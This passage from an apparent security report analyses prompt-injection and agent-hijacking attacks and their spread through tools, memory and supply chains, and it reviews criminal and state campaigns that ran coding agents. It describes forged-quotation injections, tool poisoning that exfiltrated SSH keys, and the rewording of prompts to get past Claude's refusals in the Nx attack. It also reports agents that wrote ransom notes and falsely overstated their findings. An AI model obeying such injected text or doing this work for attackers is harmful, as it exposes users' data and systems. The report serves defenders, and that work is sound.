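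The advisory does not explain how Microsoft checked, though Microsoft was well placed to check because it ran both Copilot and the Teams service that carried the data out. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system, but the only known leaks occurred in researchers' tests. EchoLeak is strong evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that criminals were stealing data this way.

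### What browsers, coding agents and enterprise assistants can reach

The same five stages apply to other agents, but the damage depends on what the agent can reach.

A browser agent reads and clicks on web pages for its user, often on sites where the user is already logged in. OpenAI released one in October 2025 as part of its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Fortune (2025) reports that security researchers soon showed how a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent's behaviour. OpenAI advises people to use the agent logged out when possible, according to The Decoder. Staying logged out prevents a hijacked agent from reading the user's email or spending money from their accounts, though it can still mislead them.

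Coding agents can read a developer's files, change code, run commands and find secrets such as passwords, all of which *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists as risks. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs documented a case involving GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. As Zoppi Serpa and colleagues retell it, a developer asked an AI assistant to check a project's open issues, which are reports of bugs and requests for changes. One issue contained an attacker's instructions, and the assistant published data from the developer's private repositories.

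The GitHub attacker didn't need a trick with images because the assistant could already publish. A coding agent can also do damage without leaking anything. In a hypothetical example from *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a user asks an assistant to find a popular project and set it up. The project's introductory file contains instructions for AI systems to download and run a program, and the assistant follows them. The attacker's software then runs on the user's computer, where it can do harm long after the agent has finished.

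| Setting | What the agent can reach | Documented case | How the attack takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent | Web pages, and any accounts that are logged in | Words hidden in a Google Doc manipulated ChatGPT Atlas (Fortune) | Clicks, forms and messages on websites |
| Coding agent | Files, commands, stored passwords and code repositories | A GitHub issue made an assistant publish private data (Zoppi Serpa and colleagues) | Published code, changed files or programs that it runs |
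| Enterprise assistant | Emails, documents and chats that the employee can read | An email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data (Ravia) | Links and images in answers, or any tools it has for sending |

Of the three, a coding agent that can run commands freely has the most power, because its commands can do almost anything the developer's account can. The Copilot attack required much more ingenuity, because the assistant could read a great deal but had few ways to act. An enterprise assistant that can also send email is more dangerous, because an attacker may not need to find a flaw in how it displays images.

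### Why models comply

Crude injections tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, and recent models often recognise them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person into helping. Three kinds of deception especially help explain why a model obeys an injection.

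**The text claims authority.** *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested email assistants whose users had asked only for a summary. The emails asked for a reply, and some also claimed, without support, that the assistant had permission to send one. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, sent an email 54.0% of the time with this claim and 49.8% without it. The claim made little difference, so the model's main problem was that it treated the request as sufficient reason to reply.

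Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to fool and complied with these emails in under 1% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second instance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the attacker and revise the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios. The most common successful tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user and include it in the email as part of a quoted conversation. In one example, the assistant identified the original email as an injection in its reasoning, but after reading the forged conversation, it said the user had "explicitly stated" the permission. The attacking instance could see the assistant's system prompt, which would not always be possible in practice.

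Ye and colleagues found that models identify who is speaking partly by how text sounds, which helps explain why a forged quotation works so well. A plain statement of who is speaking can also influence this. Ye and colleagues put one command into 212 wrappers and measured how strongly a model registered it as coming from the user. Wrappers that declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by this measure.

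A model scrutinizes text even less when it mistakes that text for its own reasoning. In another of their experiments, forged reasoning succeeded 60% of the time with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, and 63% of the time with a plausible one.

**The instruction blends into the task.** An unrelated request is easier for the agent to dismiss. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to draft a thank-you email while an injection told it to copy in a hidden recipient. The attack never succeeded, and the paper suggests the two tasks were too different. This is a single scenario, so it only weakly supports the explanation.

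Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests at once. The user had authorised the first, an internal job such as updating a tracker, but not the second, sending something to an outsider. Nobody in the thread lied or claimed special authority. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user explicitly said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

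The models had apparently treated permission for one request as permission for the one beside it. An attacker could exploit this by attaching a harmful request to a legitimate one. The result also suggests that some hijacks succeed because the user never said where the agent's permission ended.

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) uses the term "procedural integration" for disguising an injected instruction as a prerequisite of the user's task. The agent can then carry out the instruction as if it were part of that task.

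In an example from *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a user who wants to replicate a project asks an agent to download its dataset. The documentation page contains a planted instruction, which falsely says that the download involves opening ten terminals (command windows). A separate AI checker, designed to catch actions that depart from the user's goal, reads the page and approves the step because it seems to be part of the download. Opening ten terminals does little damage, but an attacker could disguise a harmful command in the same way. Genuine installation guides often contain strange-looking steps, so an agent that refused them all would be of little use to developers.

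### Whether a model could ever tell

Ye and colleagues attribute models' compliance with injected instructions to errors in identifying where text comes from. If they are right, a model that reliably tracked the source of every word would resist many more attacks. For instance, it would detect that a message presented as the user's had arrived in a stranger's email.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this would still not be enough. Suppose someone requests a travel refund by email and says that the head of department has approved it. This is a factual claim, and the agent should act on it if it is true. Correctly labelling the claim as the sender's words does not show whether it is true.

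The proof considers two situations, one in which the approval is genuine and one in which an attacker invented it. The agent has the same information in both, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*. It therefore falls for the false claim with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other.

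This holds only while the agent has no way to check. If it can ask the head of department or verify a digital signature on the approval, the two situations no longer look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that such pairs will always exist. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible because less supervision removes the most obvious check, asking a person.

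The same problem limits filters that check only the incoming email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter from Meta, on pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which asserted authority in only one of the two. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the filters had no information about what the user had authorised, and a person shown only the emails might not have done much better. The test is also weak evidence of how well such filters catch cruder attacks.

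Many attacks are also less ambiguous than a disputed refund. An employee who asks Copilot about leave doesn't want it to send the company's most sensitive information to a stranger's server in the address of an image, and an approval quoted in an email wouldn't make that a sensible way to answer. EchoLeak was hard to recognise as an attack from the wording of its email, and much easier to recognise from the action the email requested.

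## Tracing attacks that persist and spread through tools, extensions and memory

EchoLeak could take only what was in Copilot's context when an employee asked a question, and it could take more only if Copilot retrieved the attacker's email again. An attacker who wants more has to keep control of the agent after the conversation ends, or use it to reach other agents and computers.

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that prompt injection has become the first step of such longer attacks. They call the attacker's text "promptware" because it can act as malware, and they divide its progress into seven stages. The term "kill chain" comes from conventional security, where it means an intrusion viewed as a series of steps that a defender can interrupt.

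### Seven stages, from first contact to final objective

In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on ChatGPT that went through five of the seven stages. It began with initial access, which means getting the attacker's text into the model's context. Rehberger put the text on a web page, and ChatGPT read the page.

Privilege escalation gets the model to do something it would normally refuse. An intruder on an ordinary computer escalates by gaining an administrator's rights, but a model already has the ability and is restrained only by its training or instructions. Brodt and colleagues call this stage jailbreaking, even though the text comes from an outsider rather than the user. In Rehberger's attack, text that overrode ChatGPT's earlier instructions was enough to make it save a new entry in its long-term memory.

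That entry gave the attack persistence, because ChatGPT loaded it into every later conversation. It also provided command and control, a way for the attacker to send new orders without touching the victim's account again. The entry contained instructions for ChatGPT to open a page on GitHub, follow the orders posted there, and use the next numbered page the next time. The final stage, actions on objective, was the theft of the user's data.

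Rehberger wrote the injected text specifically for ChatGPT, so the attack skipped reconnaissance, the step in which injected text gets the model to find out what files, tools and storage it can reach. A conventional intruder does reconnaissance before breaking in, but someone who plants text on a web page may have to leave it until after the injection, because they may not know which assistant will read the text.

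The attack also did not include lateral movement, the stage in which an attack spreads from one agent, application or user to another. Brodt and colleagues illustrate this stage with a 2025 demonstration in which a calendar invitation contained instructions for Google Assistant. The assistant did not act on them until the user typed something like "thanks", when it opened a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. A common defence stops an agent from changing its plans just after it reads untrusted content. The delay helped the attack get past this defence because the action seemed to follow from the user's own message.

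### What 36 coded cases can prove

Brodt and colleagues coded 36 studies and incidents, dated February 2023 to January 2026, by the stages each one reached.

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

By this count, 22 attacks reached four stages or more, although the paper gives the number as at least 21 in its abstract and at least 15 in its introduction. None reached six. Persistence appears in none of the 2023 cases, five of the 12 from 2024 and 12 of the 21 since. Lateral movement rose from none to three and then eight over the same periods. Reconnaissance appears only once, and command and control through prompts twice, in Rehberger's attack and in one on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026.

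The average number of stages rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and then only to 4.0, so the increase was less steady than Brodt and colleagues describe. Most of it depends on a comparison with three cases from 2023. One of these is the work of Greshake and colleagues, which Brodt and colleagues coded as three stages based on Bing Chat and plugins. But in the same paper, mock assistants also saved an attack to memory and forwarded a hostile email to other people, so researchers knew how to make an injection persist and spread in February 2023. The later growth probably has more to do with companies adding memory, mailboxes and command lines to products people use.

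The coding also defines persistence loosely. EchoLeak counts as persistent because its email sat in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, and by that standard almost any attack by email would qualify. Truong-Le and colleagues classify an attack as memory or retrieval poisoning only if the poisoned storage is essential to it, and not just the way the text arrived. Excluding the cases that depend on retrieval reduces the persistent ones to two of 12 in 2024 and six of 21 since.

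Almost all of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers. In one exception, in November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000, which was the prize in a public game that invited people to try. Researchers have much more reason to publish new, elaborate attacks than failed ones. The table is good evidence that attackers could complete each stage against some system, but we can't tell from it how often criminals do so or whether their attacks are getting longer.

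### Tools that carry instructions

An attack is easier when the user has already chosen to trust whatever carries the attacker's instructions. Many agents connect to outside tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools and describes each one. The agent's software puts these descriptions into the model's context so that the model can tell what each tool is for.

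Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term "tool poisoning" for hiding instructions in a tool's description. The company built a tool that added two numbers, but the tool's description also told the model to read two files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. One file held the settings, often including passwords, for the user's other tools. The other held an SSH key, which lets whoever has it log in to other computers. Cursor, a popular AI code editor, sent the contents of both files. It first asked the user to approve the tool call, but the dialog box hid most of the call's contents, including the key.

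A tool description is in the agent's context from the start, beside the developer's own instructions, whereas a web page affects an agent only if the agent opens it. The model also has to follow tool descriptions to use the tools. The user has agreed to the tool, though usually after seeing only a simplified version of its description.

After that approval, the server can send a different description, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull", and many users would never know. The usual remedy is pinning, in which the software records exactly which version the user approved and refuses any other. Pinning works only if the software checks that the installed code matches the approved version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that the company AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all accepted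 pinned plugins, but none performed this check.

A malicious tool can do harm without running. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that offered the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a claim that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, it used the trusted email tool to send the message to the attacker, so the malicious tool did not have to appear in the log of actions. An investigator therefore needs the descriptions of all connected tools as they were on the day of the attack, including tools the agent never called.

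Other trusted components can steer an agent without any text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found such a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome in July 2026. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that a person had clicked. Any other extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on the mode that lets Claude act without asking, this happened silently. A filter for suspicious wording would not help, because Anthropic had written the task.

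### Skills and packages that users install

A skill is a set of instructions, often with some code, that teaches an agent to do a particular kind of job. An agent might reasonably ignore orders in a stranger's email, but the skills people install are useless unless the agent follows them.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security company Zenity Labs had found attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. People had downloaded one family of these skills 1.7 million times. The number of victims may be lower, since one person can download a skill repeatedly and some downloads may have come before the attackers added the code.

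A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers use in their programs. Installing one can immediately run a script with all the permissions of the person who installed it, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade a model. Some attacks, though, use written instructions to get a model to install the package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a case in which someone left a file of instructions among a user's downloads, hoping that OpenAI's coding agent Codex would read it and install a malicious package.

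*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports Google's view that AI coding tools have significantly expanded software supply chain risks. This is plausible because a coding agent can choose and install packages faster than its user can check them.

### False entries in long-term memory

Many assistants save notes about their users and load them into later conversations. An attacker can rely more on a planted note than on a planted document, which has no effect until a question leads the assistant to retrieve it. In September 2024, Rehberger showed that a web page could write an entry into ChatGPT's memory that made ChatGPT keep leaking data in later sessions. A similar attack worked on Windsurf, a code editor, in 2025.

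A malicious memory entry can look like an ordinary fact. Suppose a web page gets an assistant to save to memory that its user's accountant has a new email address. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to send the accountant some tax papers, and it sends them to the attacker. The user did ask for the papers to be sent, and a filter would find no suspicious instruction in the conversation.

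Memory is dangerous partly because it can hide where text came from. Once an assistant saves a claim from a stranger's web page, the claim can look like one of the user's own details, which the assistant has good reason to rely on. Taking down the page doesn't end the attack, because the entry remains in memory. To trace a false entry, an investigator needs to know when it was saved and what the assistant had just been reading, so the software should record both with every entry.

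### The Nx packages, August 2025

Nx is a free tool for managing large software projects, and developers install it about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published altered versions on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, where they stayed for four hours. According to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), an account by the company behind Nx, the attacker had proposed a change to Nx's code with commands hidden in the change's title. An automated check mishandled the title and ran the commands with the project's permissions, which let the attacker steal the token used to publish new versions of Nx.

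When a developer installed an altered version, a script gathered access tokens and other secrets and published them in a new public repository on the developer's own GitHub account. The script also looked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission requests turned off and prompted it to list files that might be sensitive. The script then uploaded the listed files. Because the developer had already installed the AI tool and logged in, the attacker could use a working agent without paying for it. In this report's terms, this was hijacking through a malicious component.

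*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, a cloud security company that helped victims respond, describes what followed. More than 1,700 users had secrets published. The attacker then used leaked GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts, about two thirds of which belonged to organisations. Starting on 31 August, two compromised accounts exposed more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories that listed them. Those tokens let the attack continue beyond the four hours without poisoned memory or a hidden prompt.

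The AI tools added little to the damage. Only about half of the victims had one installed, and some of those tools lacked credit or a valid login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The attacker rewrote the prompt twice during the attack, and a version that presented the search as authorised security testing led to refusals. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini couldn't look outside its working folder. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

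The AI search got data out in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files uploaded this way, while the first phase as a whole leaked more than 2,000, so the ordinary script did most of the harm. But the AI search may do better in future attacks, because a more careful attacker could fix the hurried prompt that caused several of its problems, such as searching the wrong folder.

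Nx is not among the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues coded. Their definition covers attacks that start with a prompt, and the Nx attack started with ordinary code. Someone who looked only for prompt injection would miss a case in which an attacker turned people's AI tools against them.

### Cline and Cursor in 2026

In February 2026, an attack on Cline, a coding agent, started with a prompt. Cline's developers used Claude Code to sort bug reports posted on the project's GitHub page. As Willison (2026) explains, Claude Code ran whenever anyone opened a report, it could execute commands, and its prompt included the report's title. A stranger could make it run a command by putting instructions in the title. The researcher Adnan Khan published this flaw on 9 February, after getting no response to earlier warnings.

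Eight days later, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a bug report whose title contained a prompt injection. Nx's attacker had also hidden commands in a title, but a badly written script ran them there, while a language model ran the ones at Cline.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the altered version was available for about eight hours and differed only in that it also installed OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent in the matplotlib case. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people were probably affected, since automated systems also download packages and some people may have installed it twice.

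The harm seems to have been slight. Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that no malicious code reached anyone. But OpenClaw can take far-reaching actions on a computer, and these users never agreed to install it. The attacker could have used the same access to deliver something like the Nx script. The Cline attack is the clearest case from 2026 of a real attacker using prompt injection to put unwanted software on other people's computers.

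In a similar-looking breach at Cursor, the company's marketplace offered an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours on 29 October 2026. Cursor's *Security notice* says that at most 5,000 users were affected. The extension sent the attackers details of each computer and tried to install a lasting back door, which failed on most machines because of errors in the code and a lack of administrator rights. None of the steps Cursor lists gave Claude Code any instructions, so the attackers exploited people's trust in an AI product without hijacking the agent itself. Cursor's notice names version 2.1.313, but *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* also lists 2.1.312, so anyone checking a computer should look for both.

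According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the attackers obtained a key from one of Cursor's suppliers and used it to read old coding agent transcripts, mostly from 2025. Some transcripts still contained working credentials, which gave the attackers access to more of Cursor's systems. Cursor says fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials compromised. Investigators need transcripts like these to work out what an agent did, but a company that keeps them has to protect them as carefully as its passwords.

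### Injections that copy themselves

A worm is malware that spreads from one victim to the next without further work by the attacker. In Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024, researchers sent an email that made an AI email assistant copy the hostile text into its outgoing messages. Any assistant that read one of those messages could then do the same. Brodt and colleagues list two more AI worms. Prompt Infection, from October 2024, spread between agents in one system, and AgentHopper, from December 2025, spread between coding agents through shared repositories. All three were researchers' demonstrations, and no self-copying injection is known to have spread among the public.

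However, ordinary worms have begun to use AI tools. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm from mid-2026 that planted the same malicious program in seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. These files can run commands as soon as a developer opens a folder. Because Miasma spread as code, it didn't have to get a model to follow its instructions at every step, as a self-copying injection does.

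That requirement makes an outbreak harder to start. An outbreak grows only if each victim produces more than one new victim on average. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hijacked assistant sends 20 messages containing the hostile text, a quarter of them reach another assistant that reads them, and one in ten of those assistants complies. Each victim then produces 20 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5 new victims on average, and the outbreak dies out. If four in ten complied, each victim would produce two new victims, and the number of new victims would double at every step.

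In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, recycled attacks worked less than 1% of the time on some recent models. If assistants complied with a worm's injection at that rate, each hijacked assistant would have to reach more than 100 others for it to keep spreading. A worm that sends the same text every time is also easy to block once someone has reported it. A worm would be more dangerous if each hijacked model rewrote the text for its next target, and the swarm that Kurakin and colleagues built shows that models can already revise attacks in this way.

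## Recognising and stopping an attacker who runs the agent

The attacker behind the altered Nx packages used AI tools that victims had already installed to search their computers. Attackers can also use their own agent for an attack, which is often simpler.

Someone whose agent was hijacked can search its records for planted text. When the attacker runs the agent, the victim has only the usual traces of a break-in, such as strange logins and copied files. The attacker or the model's provider holds the agent's instructions and reasoning. Public knowledge of these attacks therefore comes mostly from AI companies that examined their own logs and from researchers who found attackers' records exposed on the internet.

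### Data extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data, then demanded money under threat of publishing it. In about a month, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Unlike ordinary ransomware, the attack left victims' files readable.

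The criminal gave Claude Code general goals and a file of preferred methods. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped with the break-ins, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. It also made decisions that a criminal might be expected to make personally, such as which data to take. It analysed the victims' stolen financial records to set ransoms and wrote ransom notes that quoted exact figures and threatened each victim with trouble from its own regulators.

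Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid a ransom, and its use of "potentially" makes it unclear how badly each of the 17 suffered. The ransom notes in its report are simulated examples, so outsiders can't judge the originals. The company banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

### Who decided what in the espionage campaign

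Anthropic detected a more elaborate operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

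The group had written software that ran many copies of Claude Code at once and kept track of each attack. A person entered a target, and the agents mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source programs that security testers also use. In both this campaign and the extortion case, the attackers disguised their purpose to get Claude to cooperate.

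The agents needed a person's approval before they broke in, before they used stolen passwords to reach further systems, and before they settled which data to take. In a shorter account of the case, Anthropic estimated that each campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points. Its full report gives two examples of how the work divided:

| Task | Agent's time | Person's time | What the person did |
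|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it to get in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take |

The operators also had to check everything Claude claimed, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

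Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its classifiers.

### The dispute over 80 to 90%

Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. Security researchers soon objected. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, critics say the company probably exaggerated the AI's independence and played down the human work, and some suspect the claims were marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* and *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describe similar doubts.

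The critics are right that the percentage is hard to interpret. Anthropic says it considered the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it gives no formula. An agent that makes several requests a second will dominate any count of actions, even if one human decision determined all of them. In the two examples above, people contributed about 3% to 5% of the working time, if the shorter human times are paired with the shorter agent times and the longer with the longer. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10 to 20% of the effort across the whole campaign. The rest of the campaign may have needed more supervision, but the percentage also depends on what is counted.

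Anthropic also saw only the work that went through Claude. The operators may have chosen targets, written software and tested stolen passwords elsewhere, and there are signs that they passed their access to other teams afterwards. Any such work would raise the share of the work done by humans.

Outsiders could check little in the espionage report because it names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists such traces for several later cases. It also concedes that people "have retained the decisions that matter most to them". This later report gives the critics some of what they asked for, though it does not reply to them directly.

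The disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. TechRadar accepts that AI carried out a significant portion of the attack, and its critics mainly say that professionals already knew AI speeds up hacking. Defenders need to know how fast an attacker can move and how many targets one person can handle, and neither depends much on whether AI carried out 60% or 90% of the attack.

### Spies, extortionists and a lone activist

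By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated. AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations Anthropic described, all of which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are the most notable cases it found, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

| Who ran the agents | What the agents did | What people did | Reported result |
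|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking espionage group | Set up phishing, ran parts of the intrusions and organised stolen data | Chose targets and refined the agents' instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted, with mail taken from at least eight |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Explored victims' systems, wrote scripts and copied data | Set general goals and decided how to profit | In one case, data taken from about 200 clients of a software provider |
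| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Looked for unknown flaws in security products and surveyed government networks | Built the system, used its results and joined in the break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted, with access or data obtained in at least three cases |
| A French-speaking activist working alone | Surveyed political organisations' systems, reviewed code and assessed findings | Chose targets and published stolen data | 42 organisations tracked, with internal access to at least 14 |

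Most of these figures come only from Anthropic. But Microsoft had already described one method that the Russian-speaking group used, which was to attack hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi providers. Microsoft named it CaptiveCrunch in July 2026.

Attackers have also found ways to catch the invented findings that troubled the operators in 2025. The Chinese-speaking group had its agents test attacks on laboratory copies of the products they were studying. The activist used different AI models to assess findings. Another criminal group automatically retested each claimed way into a system before adding it to a report. Hacking suits automated checking because a password, for example, either works or doesn't, so software can discard many false claims without a person's help. Invented findings still waste time and money, but they are now a weaker reason to expect a person to be involved at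 every step.

Automation can also make malware detection less effective. When a security product recognised the Russian-speaking group's malware, AI agents altered and retested it until the product no longer did. Previously, attackers had to do some skilled work to evade each new detection. Anthropic says capable attackers could now, at least in theory, change their malware faster than defenders can write new detections.

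More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and the agents let them exploit more of these at once. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

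### An attack with no human in the loop

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on 16 November 2026 that agentic attacks had crossed a significant threshold. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe they found the first attack that AI ran from start to finish.

The analysts call the system "exploit_agent". It compares the code of widely used software before and after a security fix to look for the flaw that the fix repairs. It then works out how to exploit the flaw and automatically attacks computers that don't yet have the fix. Stolen data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

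People still had to build and set up this system, and one of its files included instructions on where to enter the access keys for AI models. "No human in the loop" therefore describes only the intrusion itself, from finding a flaw to breaking in. That is still more autonomy than in the 2025 espionage campaign, where the agents waited for approval before attacking. Google examined the attackers' code and server, whereas Anthropic relied on its own records of how customers used Claude.

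Google's earlier findings make the claim more plausible. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, and said its discovery of the exploit may have prevented a planned mass attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed technical problems without an operator.

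Attackers no longer need to write such systems themselves. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns that attackers have adopted ready-made agent frameworks built for security testing. Otto reports that Google saw two open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, used against a US aerospace organisation and targets across Asia.

These systems can make a campaign sound more successful than it was. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) emphasises the number of agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. These figures show how much one attacker can attempt, but don't count break-ins. Automation also produces a lot of useless code. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds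 of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

### Where a count of 100 victims came from

Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from 25 September 2026 and breached about 100 companies. The figure comes from an investigation by Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. According to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), Fagerland had found about two dozen exposed installations of Cairn in malicious use and could watch the attackers at work. One belonged to a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies.

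Fagerland's report did not name the victims, but Reuters identified them by reviewing the hacker's Cairn activity. They included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Reuters' review makes the count better supported than most. But Fagerland and Reuters both relied on records from the attacker's own system, and an agent's report of success can be false, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed. Deere provided useful independent evidence by telling Reuters that it had taken "necessary remediation actions".

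The harm from the break-ins is less clear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. Breaking into a company's public website may give an attacker little, or a way into customer records and internal systems. So although "more than 100 companies" is a reasonable count of organisations with a compromised website, it is a poor guide to how many suffered a serious loss.

The campaign used about $5,000 worth of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Forlini puts this at roughly $50 per successful breach, excluding the hacker's time and any other costs. The same spending works out to about $4 per website attempted. At that price, an attacker can afford to try every site, even when more than nine in ten attempts fail and a human team would hardly bother.

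### Models that no provider can cut off

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own computers. The developer can't see what people do with those copies or cut off their access. DeepSeek publishes models this way but also sells access to copies it runs on its own servers. An attacker who buys that access is as visible to DeepSeek as a Claude user is to Anthropic. The money spent in the Cairn campaign suggests that its hacker was a paying customer.

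Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign built around DeepSeek. A Chinese-speaking attacker sent orders over Telegram to an agent, which looked for vulnerable systems, found tools and started attacks without further help. IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that most of the automated attacks failed because the targets were unreachable or didn't respond to the agent. Three exploits succeeded and yielded authentication cookies, which can let an attacker take over someone's logged-in session.

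In this case, the agent was more useful for finding targets than for getting into them. In its summary, Unit 42 attributes the confirmed impact to manual exploitation. IANS Research credits these successes to the attacker's "tooling", which could suggest that the agent achieved them alone.

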